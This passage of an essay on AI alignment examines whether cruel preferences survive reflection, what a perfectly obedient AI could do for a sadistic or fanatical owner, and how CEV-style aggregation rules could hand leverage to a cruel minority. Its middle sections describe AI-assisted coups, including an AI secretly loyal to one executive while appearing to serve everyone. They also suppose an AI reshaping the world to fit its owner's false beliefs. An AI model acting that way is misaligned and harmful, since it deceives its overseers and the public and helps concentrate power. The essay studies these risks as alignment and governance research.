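Thane Ruthenis, a commenter, replied that plenty of people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and that terrorising people gives a different thrill from being adored. Ruthenis added that many people also like having an out-group to be cruel to, and that in a world built to suit them, that group's suffering would be the whole point. Ruthenis thought human extinction would be better than Putin getting AGI.

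Habryka answered that such a ruler might keep some people around to terrorise, but probably wouldn't want more victims just because he had more resources. He was over 90 per cent confident that things would turn out all right in Putin's case. The reply was that a selfish dictator might not want more happy people either. He might save most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life, and keep a small court where everyone lives and dies at his whim. Terror and happiness would exist on about the same scale. Habryka said that nearly everyone wants children, and wants their children to have children, which would eventually fill the cosmos. Most people do want this, but a dictator who never intends to die may think of descendants mainly as rivals.

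Another commenter raised a more general objection. Habryka doubts that many rulers would care enough about the full complexity of other minds to create victims who really suffer, yet he assumes that the same rulers would care enough to create people who are really happy. If mindless admirers would satisfy a dictator's wish for adoration, mindless friends might satisfy his wish for company. One could answer that people who love their friends would refuse a fake, but Dennis would also refuse a fake Ruth.

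The commenters also thought that hatred could be much less calculating than Habryka supposed. One described a man so obsessed with Bob that no amount of pain is enough. Once Bob is suffering as much as possible, making another Bob is the only thing left that feels like hurting him more. Habryka thought this was a dysfunctional loop that few people would endorse on reflection. The commenter agreed that some haters would be glad to be rid of their hatred, but said others would realise that Bob would be in less pain if they stopped hating him, so they would take care to reflect in a way that protected the hatred.

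There might also be people who find beauty and depth in cruelty, as others do in art, and would want to keep exploring new kinds of cruelty. Habryka conceded that his argument about numbers doesn't cover them. He put the chance that Putin is one of them at about 3 per cent.

Whether 3 per cent is low enough depends on how bad the bad outcome is. Let an empty universe be worth 0, a good future 1 and a bad one −N, and let p be the chance of the bad one. The gamble beats an empty universe only if

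(1 − p) − pN > 0, which means N < (1 − p)/p.

If the probability p of the bad future is 3 per cent, the gamble is worth taking unless that future is more than about 32 times as bad as the good one is good. If p is 10 per cent, the limit is 9 times. One commenter would rather have no future at all than a paradise in which a single person is tortured for as long as physically possible. For somebody with those values, almost any chance of a cruel ruler is too high. Habryka considers this confused, and asks whether you would refuse a wonderful life because it included a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. Another commenter replied that being tortured for ever may be worse than the sum of the same torture split into separate tenths of a second. Because this disagreement is about how to weigh suffering, better psychology wouldn't settle the whole dispute.

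Zach Stein-Perlman raised a different doubt, that Putin might never reflect on his values. Habryka thought that an intelligent man with centuries to live would surely make himself smarter. But someone can become much better at physics and strategy without asking whether he is right to hate Bob.

### The reply of May 2026

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, posted on LessWrong on 6 May, offers a guess that between 5 and 50 per cent of people, not just a few monsters, would still want others to suffer even if they had godlike powers and nothing to fear. It suggests that the share is probably higher among the powerful, because people who won't hurt others miss many chances of promotion.

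Commenters offered lower guesses. One thought that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy when under no pressure, and perhaps 10 per cent of those who might gain absolute power. Another guessed that fewer than 5 per cent would want large-scale suffering on reflection, though more might want revenge on particular enemies. Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a monster. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* objects to someone who wants people tortured for ever because they don't share his religion, but not to someone who wants offenders to suffer in proportion to the harm they did.

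The post argues that the result of reflection may depend on whether someone gains knowledge or control over their own mind first. If Hitler first gained perfect knowledge, he would learn that the Jews didn't cause the things he blamed them for, and he would stop hating them. But if he first gained complete control over his own mind, he might worry that learning would change his values, and so make his hatred permanent before he learned anything.

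One commenter objected that if Hitler hated Jews only because he thought they caused harm, he should want to know whether they really did. This is a good point about a perfectly rational person, but extrapolation has to start with the person as he is, and people often protect beliefs they are attached to. The author added that Hitler might keep the hatred because he enjoys feeling superior. The reply was that his superiority is also a factual belief, and he could discover that it is false.

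A series of small changes could also leave someone with very different values. Commenters mentioned a thought experiment in which Gandhi accepts a series of changes, each making him slightly more willing to murder. Each seems a fair trade at the time, but the result would horrify the original Gandhi. Presumably, a cruel man could also become kind through steps so small that he never objects.

Part of this problem is what Yudkowsky calls "spread", when a person's extrapolated volition is unpredictable or could go several ways. A commenter thought this removed the worry about order, because the AI is supposed to consider all the possible routes. But suppose Dennis ends up wishing Ruth well on 60 per cent of the routes and wanting her in agony on the rest. Even if the AI knew everything about how Dennis might change, there would be no single answer to what he would want.

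### What evidence would help?

Neither side cites data on what people want after reflection. About a fifth of British and American respondents tell researchers that we should create hell, but this is what they want before reflection. Habryka wondered whether a simple survey could show if people would want to keep believing false things even on reflection. Such a survey would help with the believer who wants hell, but not with Sam, whose beliefs are all true.

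Studying people who lose their religion would be more useful. If their wish for hell rested on their belief in God, it should fade within a few years. If hell had become their idea of justice, we would expect many of them to still want the wicked to suffer for ever. Researchers would need to question them before and after they lose their religion, since people who leave may have wanted hell less to begin with.

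Experiments on attitudes to the death penalty come closest to testing the effect of reflection. In 1976, Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar gave people in Massachusetts information about the death penalty. Support fell, but less among those who wanted retribution. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents the same two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and both said they had become more certain of their original view. These results suggest that retributive preferences are harder to change than beliefs about deterrence, and that more information can strengthen an existing opinion. But the participants read only a few pages, which is far from full knowledge.

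A longer experiment could randomly assign people who want extreme punishment to spend several weeks hearing arguments for and against it and talking to prisoners and victims, then question them again a year later. Researchers could also ask whether they would take a harmless pill that removed the wish. People who would take it already partly reject the wish, while those who refuse are more like Caligula in standing by it.

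Evidence about dictators is harder to get because few of them take part in studies. In the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, one commenter who had looked at hereditary rulers under little pressure thought about half were pretty good. Others replied that stories about good kings with wicked advisers are often propaganda. A more careful comparison would look at how rulers' behavior changed as threats to them disappeared. If Habryka is right that cruelty is mostly a means of staying in power, they should have become kinder. Another commenter thought that Stalin and the Kims in North Korea became crueler.

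### What does "well" mean if some sadists never change?

Suppose the evidence eventually shows that most cruel wishes disappear on reflection, but that a few people go on wanting others to suffer whatever they learn. If AGI arrives and Victor is safe, but Sam still hates that even with full knowledge, has AGI gone well?

A realist like Parfit can say that AGI has gone well, and that Sam is wrong to deny it. Victor's safety is good whether or not Sam can see that, and even if it leaves Sam worse off.

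On a view like Street's, things go well or badly only from somebody's standpoint. The future has gone well from the standpoint of Victor and nearly everyone else, and badly from Sam's, and no further fact makes one of them right. We still don't have to respect Sam's opinion as much as Victor's, because we judge from our own standpoint, and we find Sam's opinion appalling.

Yudkowsky's theory keeps more of the realist's way of talking. According to *Normative extrapolated volition*, a person who calls something right is referring to what an extrapolation of their present self would approve of. If a pill made you want to kill people, killing still wouldn't be right. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky treats rightness as an abstract computation that doesn't change when somebody's brain does. An AI that wants only paperclips isn't mistaken about what is right, because it isn't trying to do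 what is right.

If "well" works in the same way, Victor's claim that AGI went well is true, and Sam's fury can't make it false. But if reflection leaves Sam with different values, he means something else by the word, and his claim that AGI went badly can also be true. This is awkward, because the two men seem to be disagreeing about something.

Parfit's view avoids that problem but raises another, which appears in a utilitarian critique of Yudkowsky's proposal called *CEV*: why should we care about moral truths, even if they existed in some separate realm? If philosophers somehow proved that Victor ought to suffer, most of us would still want to protect him. Parfit could reply that nobody will ever prove this, because what pain is like already gives us a reason to prevent it. But then we care about Victor's pain, and it is less clear what the separate truth adds.

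On all three views, we can protect Victor without waiting for Sam to agree. The views differ more about what to expect from an AI whose maker is cruel. If Parfit is right, a sufficiently intelligent AI might discover that its maker's aims are bad, though it would also have to care that they are. On Street's view, or Yudkowsky's, an AI that faithfully served a coherent Caligula could learn everything and still find no mistake in what he wanted.

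## What could happen if someone with such preferences controlled the AI?

Most cruel people today can't do much harm. If Sam wants to torture Victor, he has to find somewhere to do it and spend time and money on it, and he risks arrest or revenge from Victor's brothers. To make thousands of people suffer, he would need help. Even a dictator depends on guards, clerks and informers, any of whom may refuse, talk to a journalist or turn on him.

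An AI that always obeyed Sam could remove all four obstacles. It could hide his crimes from the law or, if he ran the country, enforce laws he had written himself. It could make his prisons less expensive by having machines build and run them. It could protect him from retaliation. It could also replace his human helpers, which may matter most, because any of them might have refused. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that individuals and small groups have rarely done enormous harm without controlling a state, and predicts that superintelligent AI will change this. The AI could do all this without malfunctioning, because it would be perfectly aligned with Sam.

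### Do cruel people reach power?

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that malevolent people, meaning those with very high levels of at least some of the Dark Tetrad traits, often gain power. Its main evidence is the behaviour of dictators. Hitler had men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler loved the film of their deaths and had it shown repeatedly. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Mao enjoyed watching torture and acting out what the victims went through. The paper adds that dark traits may be unusually common among leaders, because people who have them often crave power and may be better at getting it.

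These cases show that sadists can come to power, but not how often they do. Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability or extremist ideology may explain the harm better. But they mention rulers such as Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew, who rose within fairly autocratic systems and enacted relatively beneficial policies. This suggests that a ruler's character makes some difference.

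But only one of the four traits, sadism, involves enjoying suffering. A narcissist wants admiration and a Machiavellian wants to win. Either may kill thousands of people to get what they want, but neither has any reason to keep their enemies in pain after winning. So rulers who want suffering for its own sake are probably rarer than malevolent rulers in general.

Althaus and Baumann's worst case is a Hitler or Stalin with an aligned AGI and the technology to copy his mind into a computer, so that he never dies. In the past, foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and Stalin's and Mao's rule ended when they died. An immortal ruler with no rivals would not face either threat.

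### Taking power with AI

A sadist who isn't in power when AGI arrives could use it to seize power. A 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research group Forethought describes how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. As *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* summarises it, one danger is an AI secretly loyal to a particular person, such as an executive at the company that built it. The AI could appear to serve everybody until that person told it to do otherwise. Another danger is that a few people get exclusive access to an AI that could help them take over. The proposed safeguards include training AIs to refuse to help with any coup, checking them for secret loyalties, protecting them from theft and giving more people access to their capabilities.

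Most fanatics who have taken power, such as Lenin and Mao, did so through violent coups or revolutions. An AI might make violence less necessary by manipulating people instead, which could tempt people who would never start a civil war to attempt a coup. Fanatics and malevolent people might then be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt one, but they would differ more in what they did if they succeeded.

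Someone with such preferences might not need a coup to control the AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a commenter argued that if an American company wins the race to superintelligence, its chief executive or board will control the superintelligence by default. The commenter thought the government might well step in before then. If it didn't, a great deal would depend on the character of a few unelected people.

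### Suffering as punishment

Some of the most dangerous people may take no pleasure in cruelty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. By its count, fanatics were responsible for 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800. The researchers say that they aren't historians and that many of their classifications are uncertain.

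They expect intentions to matter more as technology improves. Most harm today comes from things like disease and accidents, which nobody wants. If advanced technology gets rid of most of that harm, the suffering that remains will depend more on what powerful people want for its own sake.

Sam's hatred is directed at one person, Victor, but a fanatic may think that millions deserve to suffer forever. Surveys suggest that a substantial minority might accept a man-made hell, but most believers would probably think it blasphemous to build one, since Christianity and Islam leave the judgement of sinners to God.

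Some fanatics who controlled an AI might want to make their scriptures come true. The Islamist group ISIS spent resources trying to hold Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because a prophecy placed a final battle there. An AI that tried too hard to please its owner might build the paradise he expected, and add a hell because his holy book said the blessed could see one. Both possibilities are speculative. But secular fanatics could also inflict suffering, and the torture in Stalin's camps and the Khmer Rouge's prisons seems to have gone beyond what deterrence or interrogation required.

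An AI that cared about its owner's happiness might not talk him out of such beliefs. If he had spent his life torturing heretics, the truth would show him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. The AI might decide that it was kinder to make the world fit his beliefs.

A fanatical movement would not necessarily run out of victims either. Its members may compete to prove their loyalty, so that anyone who suggests merely executing an enemy looks like a traitor. This happened to some extent in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and in Mao's Cultural Revolution. Over time, members can widen their definition of an enemy to include people who were loyal the year before.

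### Is fanaticism the right thing to worry about?

A commenter on LessWrong objected that the Mongols conquered much of Asia without considering their enemies evil. The commenter argued that atrocities come mainly from unequal power, and that the best protection is to spread power so that people can fight back. One reply was that a conqueror who wants only an empire has no reason to make anyone suffer forever. The reply is right about motives, but spreading power can protect people even if nobody knows which leader is cruel, or if a kind leader stops being kind.

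On the Effective Altruism Forum, a sociologist replying to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* brought up Indonesia's anti-communist purges of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people. The United States supported the purges while presenting itself as a defender of freedom. One of the post's authors answered that fanatical anti-communism drove the killings, which violated liberal principles. Another commenter pointed out that communists can defend communism against Stalin's crimes in much the same way. The author replied that liberal states have courts, elections and a free press to expose and correct such crimes. This advantage lasts only while those institutions can still restrain whoever controls the AI.

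Spreading power may also leave fanatics with a share of it. Other countries leave North Korea's government in place partly because removing it would be so dangerous. If advanced technology makes defence easier, a cruel regime could last indefinitely alongside kinder ones.

### How much suffering could a rare preference cause?

Suppose one person in a thousand would use an AI to torment as many people as possible. If everyone got an equal share of the world's resources, these people would have 0.1 per cent between them. If one person chosen at random got everything, there would be a 0.1 per cent chance that it was one of them, so their average share would be the same. But if each of them is ten times as likely as anyone else to win a struggle for power, the chance that one of them controls everything rises to about 1 per cent.

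The amount of suffering also depends on whether such a ruler would create new victims, which Habryka thinks very few people would do. A ruler who always wants more victims can double their number whenever his resources double. If 999 out of 1,000 cruel rulers stop at 10,000 victims and the other creates a trillion, that one ruler causes almost all the suffering. So it matters a great deal whether "very few" means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

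Selfish sadists may be easier to satisfy than fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that most people would be quite happy with a galaxy or two, while people with moral aims tend to want more. Someone who tortures for pleasure may get bored or run out of time to watch, but someone who believes that justice requires suffering has less reason to stop as long as there are people he considers guilty.

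Optimists can reply that nearly everyone prefers happiness to suffering, so most of the future's resources should go towards good lives. Fanatics also start from a weak position. Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, the three authoritarian states that the post considers clearly fanatical, account for only about 0.5 per cent of world income. Fanatics find it hard to form broad alliances, and they often reject evidence they need. The Nazis' nuclear programme, for example, failed partly because they dismissed relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics".

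All this makes a future consisting mostly of torment unlikely. But a small amount of torment could still outweigh a large amount of ordinary good. Let g be the share of resources that goes towards good lives and t the share that goes towards torment. If the torment is w times as bad as an equally costly amount of good life is good, the future is worse than an empty universe when

t × w > g.

If t is 1 per cent and g is 99 per cent, this happens when w is above 99. If t is still 1 per cent but g is only 10 per cent, because people spend most of the resources on things that make nobody happy, w only has to be above 10.

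We can think of w as the number of extra days of ordinary happy life that would make up for a day of the worst torture. Many people would refuse that trade even for a hundred days. However, an AI could make lives far better than ordinary happy ones, which would lower w. If t is one in a million, w would have to be close to a million for torment to outweigh good lives that take up nearly everything else. For many values of t and w, the optimists are therefore right that the total would be good, but the future still wouldn't be good for the people being tormented.

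### Would measures against sadism reduce suffering?

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any that has existed so far. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (Buhler, 2025) lists what could give sadists enough influence to cause such suffering. In Buhler's account, the number of sadistic people or AIs depends on how widely ideas that encourage sadism spread, how developers train AIs, and people's genes and upbringing. Whether sadists can gain decisive influence depends on whether they see reasons to seek it and know how, and on how well other people's safeguards work.

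Althaus and Baumann propose measures against several of these risks. They want tests for malevolence that are hard to cheat, since a clever sadist can lie on a questionnaire. Researchers might interview people's former colleagues, or scan people's brains while they watch others in pain. Governments and companies could use the tests for very powerful positions, as they already do with security clearances. AI developers could also screen the people whose feedback shapes powerful AIs. They also suggest reducing political instability and polarisation, because both may help malevolent people gain power.

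Tests for malevolence would make mistakes. If 1 per cent of candidates are malevolent and a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, most of the people it flags will be innocent. A government could also misuse a trusted test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

Althaus and Baumann's most controversial proposal is that, if parents begin choosing embryos by their genes, they should avoid those with the highest genetic scores for dark traits. They don't advocate genetic enhancement itself, and they warn that a regime could use the same methods to breed out rebelliousness. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours rates work on the whole problem as "sometimes recommended", partly because it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities than for its top priorities.

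The first of Buhler's two tests for any such measure is whether it reduces the power of sadism relative to other preferences. A campaign against man-made hells might fail this test by giving the idea to someone who would never have thought of it. Buhler takes this danger seriously because he thinks it very unlikely by default that anyone would create suffering on such a scale out of sadism.

The second test is whether the measure reduces suffering overall. Suppose sadistic leaders are also reckless, and screening keeps them away from advanced AI. Sadists then have less power, so the measure passes the first test. But a reckless leader might have destroyed civilisation, while several careful ones may survive, spread through space and fight each other. If the reckless sadist would wipe everyone out nine times in ten and otherwise cause 100 units of suffering, the average is 10 units. If the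 careful leaders would survive nine times in ten and their wars would then cause 20 units, the average is 18, so screening increases expected suffering.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on recklessness leading to extinction more often than to long wars. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent leaders to make great-power wars and arms races more likely, which would favour screening. The calculation also leaves out the good lives that survival makes possible. So the example seems a poor reason to let a sadist control the AI.

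The second test may be more useful for choosing between measures. Buhler notes that spite, unlike sadism, can sometimes protect people from bullies. If developers trained an AI never to frustrate anyone's wishes, it would not want to make anyone suffer, but it might let Sam do whatever he wanted to Victor.

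## Can an AI serve everyone's wishes without giving power to the cruel?

An AI that served all of humanity, with no single owner, could still give power to people like Sam. It would need a rule for combining everyone's wishes, and some of the obvious rules give sadists influence far out of proportion to their numbers. This could happen even though Sam is only one of eight billion people and nearly everyone else would want Victor left in peace.

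### How CEV combines people's wishes

The best-known design for such an AI is CEV, which first extrapolates each living person's wishes and then acts on the ones they share. The first step may make some people kinder, but if it leaves a few sadists as they are, the second step has to combine their wishes with everyone else's.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) didn't want the second step to be a simple majority vote. If 60 per cent of people have a weak, confused wish for something, and 10 per cent have a strong, clear wish against it, the 10 per cent may win. He also wanted it to be easier to stop the AI from acting than to make it act. The more specific the future that people want to avoid, the fewer of them need to object.

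These rules would protect Victor quite well. His torture is a specific thing to avoid, so he and his friends could probably block it. A fanatic who objects to every future in which heretics go unpunished is trying to rule out nearly every possible future, which would take far more agreement. But before he finished the paper, Yudkowsky decided that the AI should start with such rules only if they didn't make it too hard for people to agree on better ones.

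When people's wishes conflict, the AI should mostly avoid intervening. Arbital gives the example of pizza toppings, which an AI could leave to each person while protecting everyone from being killed. Sometimes the AI has to choose, as when two people ask for juice and it can carry only one kind. It should then bring a kind they both like. If there isn't one, it should look for a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, and toss a coin to decide whose preference to favor.

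Sam and Victor have no compromise like the juice. A later version of CEV included something close to tossing a coin over whether Sam may torture Victor, though that is obviously not what Yudkowsky had in mind.

### A parliament of delegates

In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people who are unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament where delegates for each theory bargain. Arbital's 2016 entry applied the idea to CEV, with delegates for people instead of theories.

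This arrangement is attractive because a delegate can give way on matters its client hardly cares about in return for support on the one that matters most. Arbital applies this to animals. Most people would probably gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them everything else, so a small minority that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. Unfortunately, the same arrangement helps any minority that cares intensely about one thing, including people who want to hurt others.

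*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) explains that the delegates have to bargain as if the AI will settle the vote by a lottery in which a proposal with 1 per cent of the votes has a 1 per cent chance of winning. The AI doesn't actually hold the lottery, but without the pretence any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everybody else, because the minority would have nothing to bargain with.

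Each delegate therefore compares every deal with the random-dictator baseline, a lottery in which one randomly chosen person decides everything.

### What 1 per cent can demand

A reader of Cederborg's post suggested testing for the problem in a simple case involving five people, cake and spanking. Suppose four of them want everyone to have cake, while the fifth wants cake for himself and spankings for the others. With no deal, each of the four has a four-in-five chance of cake and a one-in-five chance of a spanking. If a spanking is more than four times as bad as cake is good, they would rather go without cake than take that risk, so the fifth person can demand all the cake.

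In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky gives figures for humanity as a whole. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create hell for everyone else. They really want it, and aren't just threatening it to get a better deal. Compared with getting nothing, heaven is worth +1 to an ordinary person and hell is worth −100. With no deal, an ordinary person can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

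This is slightly worse than nothing. So if the 1 per cent offer to give up hell in return for the entire future, the other delegates should accept, because 0 is better than −0.01.

More generally, let p be the share of people who would choose hell and let hell be worth −H. The lottery is then worth (1 − p) − pH to an ordinary person, which is below zero when

p > 1/(1 + H).

If hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good (H = 100), the cruel could hold everyone else to ransom once they exceeded 1/101 of the population, or just under 1 per cent. If hell is 10,000 times as bad, about one person in 10,000 is enough. If it is eight billion times as bad, a single person is enough. But if an AI could make heaven as good as hell is bad, H would be 1, and the cruel would need a majority.

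Zero is the least that ordinary people's delegates should accept, and they might get more. Suppose the 1 per cent would be about as happy with the universe's resources as with hell. If the two sides bargained as blocs and split the gains evenly, ordinary people would keep about half the future. Giving the other half to 1 per cent of the population in exchange for not torturing anyone would still be an enormous concession.

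Some sadists wouldn't accept resources in place of suffering. If Sam cares about nothing except other people's suffering, a galaxy is no use to him without victims. He would hold out for a deal that included some suffering.

### Maximum and lesser punishment

Cederborg considers fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible, which he calls the maximum punishment. But they would trade a small chance of it for a large chance of a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates would agree to the lesser punishment because they are so afraid of the maximum one.

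Suppose the maximum punishment is worth −10,000 to a heretic and the fanatics are again 1 per cent. With no deal, a heretic's expected value is 0.99 − 100 = −99.01, so his delegate should accept a guaranteed punishment worth −99, which is almost as bad as the hell in Yudkowsky's example. This means 99 per cent of the population would vote to put themselves through something like hell to avoid a 1 per cent chance of something worse. But the AI doesn't actually draw lots, so that chance never existed, and the heretics would presumably have won if they had all voted for heaven.

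The lesser punishment can be arbitrarily bad, provided the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible. It then torments these minds for 10^15 subjective years, in the most horrific way the heretic can understand.

Measuring how much people care by the gap between their best and worst outcomes hides how bad the heretics' punishment is. On a scale from 0 for the maximum punishment to 100 for heaven, a punishment worth −99 scores about 99, as if the heretics had got nearly everything they wanted.

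The deal depends on the fanatics' willingness to compromise. If their satisfaction rose in proportion to the heretics' pain, they would gain nothing by swapping a 1 per cent chance of −10,000 for a certain −99. A fanatic might also refuse anything short of the maximum. Without a deal, the AI would count the votes and the fanatics would lose. The most dangerous people in this parliament are therefore those who would settle for less, as many believers in harsh but limited justice probably would.

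Yudkowsky conceded the point in his note on Arbital, calling it more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He added that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV anyway.

The parliamentary version had been public for about seven years by then, and the arithmetic fits on one line. Other proposals may well have equally simple flaws that nobody has noticed.

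### Majority rule and equal variance

We could drop the lottery and let the majority decide. A Condorcet rule, for example, chooses the option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. The 1 per cent who want hell would lose every vote against the rest.

However, a Condorcet rule doesn't account for how much people care. Suppose 51 per cent of people would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49 per cent hurt. If everything else stays the same, hurting the 49 per cent beats leaving them alone, even if each of the 51 gains only 0.1 and each of the 49 loses 100. For every hundred people, that is a total gain of 5.1 and a total loss of 4,900. Unlike the parliament, this rule can produce a disaster without any fanatics if a majority has a slight taste for cruelty.

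There may also be no option that beats all the others. Cederborg mentions that a parliament with a separate vote on each question can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In his version, the delegates therefore vote only once, on what kind of AI should take over.

To take account of how much people care, we need to put their preferences on a common scale. One method is to give everyone's preferences the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. This prevents anyone from gaining influence by claiming to care a million times as much as others about everything, but it gives great power to anyone who cares about only one thing.

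Suppose the AI can choose among N possible futures. Sam wants only one of them, in which a particular person suffers in a particular way, and is indifferent between the rest. He scores his favourite 1 and the others 0. His average score is 1/N, and the variance is (1/N)(1 − 1/N), or roughly 1/N, so the standard deviation is about 1/√N. To raise it to 1, we multiply his scores by about √N. His favourite future then scores about √N, and the others still score 0.

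By contrast, someone who likes half of the possible futures and dislikes the other half scores them +1 and −1, so she loses at most 2 when the AI picks a bad future over a good one. If there are N = 10^22 futures, √N is 100 billion. Eight billion people like her would lose at most 16 billion in total, so Sam would outvote them all. An AI would easily have that many futures to choose from, since 74 yes-or-no decisions can combine in more than 10^22 ways.

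Victor could cancel Sam's vote if he cared only about avoiding this one future, because he would then score it at −100 billion. But he also wants to have a good life and avoid countless other horrors, so his objection to any one of them gets little weight. The rule would give as much power as Sam has to a harmless obsessive who wanted the pebbles on a beach in one exact order.

### Changing what happens without a deal

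The most direct way to fix the parliament is to change the baseline. Suppose if the delegates fail to agree, the AI keeps everyone safe and fed and does nothing else, and this is worth 0.2 to an ordinary person. No heretic's delegate would then accept a punishment to get a deal. Fanatics might still refuse every improvement, because some may find no AI acceptable unless it punishes heretics. But the worst they could do is leave the heretics at 0.2.

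The fanatics could rightly complain that this baseline gives the heretics what they most want before the bargaining starts. Anyone who chooses this baseline has already decided that people are entitled to safety, even from fanatics who want to hurt them.

A baseline that reflects the power people already have would be worse. In a comment on Arbital, one reader questioned whether equal shares for everyone alive are the obvious choice, since others might want shares in proportion to influence, or shares for everyone who has ever lived. The reader argued that if the aim is to keep people from fighting over the AI, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to fight, and equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. Dividing influence to prevent fighting may be a realistic way to keep the peace, but it gives the most to whoever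 could cause the most trouble, including any cruel dictator with an army.

### The contributors' veto and the fallback

CEV could also go wrong without a parliament. In 2004, Yudkowsky worried that only 20 per cent of people might turn out to be nice when the AI extrapolated them. The other 80 per cent wouldn't vote for their own torment. But they would lose nothing by letting anyone with a computer do whatever they liked with it, including creating and torturing innocent minds, so they might vote to allow it.

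He still refused to write a bill of rights into the AI, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. We would advise them not to make their own moral certainties permanent, so he thought he should follow the same advice.

He let the programmers stop the AI, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the result and decide whether to go ahead, but he didn't let them steer the result.

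Arbital has a more elaborate version of this check:

1. The AI works out everyone's CEV.
2. It works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much each contributed. They can accept or reject the first result but not amend it.
3. If they reject it, the AI works out a fallback CEV. This starts with everyone again but drops those parts of people's extrapolated selves that, if they had unchecked power, wouldn't bother with what others want or care about their welfare.
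4. The contributors vote on the fallback. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

The AI also ignores tactical voting. A contributor has to judge whether the first result is too horrible to allow, not whether she would prefer the fallback.

Yudkowsky intends the fallback as poetic justice. If Sam thinks it is fine to ignore others when he has power, he can hardly complain when people with power ignore him.

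Decent contributors would presumably veto Cederborg's lesser punishment, but they might also veto moral progress. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks look at the output of their own CEV and are horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in battle. And if the contributors work for a government that wants heretics punished, they may veto an outcome that spares the heretics.

The fallback would exclude Sam if he cares about nobody. Dennis is harder to classify, because he might use absolute power to look after everyone except Ruth. Working out what other people want doesn't show kindness, since a sadist would do it to learn what hurts them most. So the AI has to ask whether someone cares about others' welfare, but an inquisitor who sincerely believes that pain will save people's souls would pass even that test.

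The fallback also needs a better baseline, because if the delegates still bargain from the random-dictator baseline, a few such mistakes are enough to reach the threshold. Suppose 1 per cent of people are sadists and the fallback catches 99 per cent of them. About one person in 10,000 is then an undetected sadist, which just reaches the threshold when H is 10,000.

### Cederborg's rule

Cederborg thinks the underlying problem is that an ordinary person, whom he calls Steve, has no real say over which preferences about him the AI adopts. Billions of other people decide that, as they decide everything else. He proposes that the AI should count a preference about Steve only if it is concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of this. The same rule would apply to everyone else the AI serves.

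The rule takes away the fanatics' bargaining power. Even if the lottery picked a fanatic, he couldn't choose hell for Victor. At worst, he could spend everything on his other wishes and leave Victor with nothing. An ordinary person's baseline then rises from −0.01 to 0.99, and the 1 per cent can demand no more than about 1 per cent of the future. (If leaving Victor with nothing means letting him starve, that is worse than 0, so the rule would need a guaranteed minimum too.)

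Like Harsanyi, Cederborg excludes only malicious wishes, so Sam still has a vote on everything else. Kind wishes for other people also count, whereas Dworkin's rule would exclude them along with all other external preferences.

The AI would have to be careful with wishes for protection. Victor wants Sam locked up, but not out of concern for Sam, and Sam wouldn't approve. If this is a preference about Sam, the rule excludes it. But Victor mainly wants to be safe, which is a preference about himself, and the AI can lock Sam up to protect him. If Victor also wants Sam to be miserable in his cell, the rule excludes that wish.

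Cederborg argues that every AI designed to do what a group wants, including every version of CEV, has the same fault. He thinks launching one would put Steve at extreme risk, even if it worked as intended. He admits that this argument won't persuade someone who wants people to suffer, or someone who wants an AI as soon as possible and doesn't care which kind.

Cederborg is right that such an AI doesn't guarantee Steve's safety. But the risk to him depends on how many cruel people there are and how the AI combines their wishes with everyone else's. Steve already lives under laws that millions of strangers vote on. He is usually safe because most of them wish him no harm, and because a constitution limits what they can do to him if that changes. Cederborg's rule would similarly limit what people could do to him through the AI.

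### Who decides what counts as concern?

Cederborg says that essentially any common-sense reading of his rule would remove the threat of the maximum punishment. This seems right, because nobody can want Victor to suffer as much as possible for Victor's own good. Milder punishments are harder to rule out.

An inquisitor might believe that ten years of pain will save Victor from an eternity of it. If the AI judges wishes only by their motive, it will accept his. To judge whether the pain would benefit Victor, the AI would need a theory of welfare, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right. Socrates argues in the *Gorgias* that a wrongdoer is better off punished, and on that view a wish to see a thief flogged could be a form of concern for the thief.

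Better information would stop an inquisitor who is wrong about hell. It might not stop someone who thinks that suffering builds character and that character matters more than comfort, because he needn't be wrong about any ordinary fact. If 1 per cent of people were like him, and what they wanted was worth −100 to everyone else, the lottery would again be worth −0.01 to an ordinary person.

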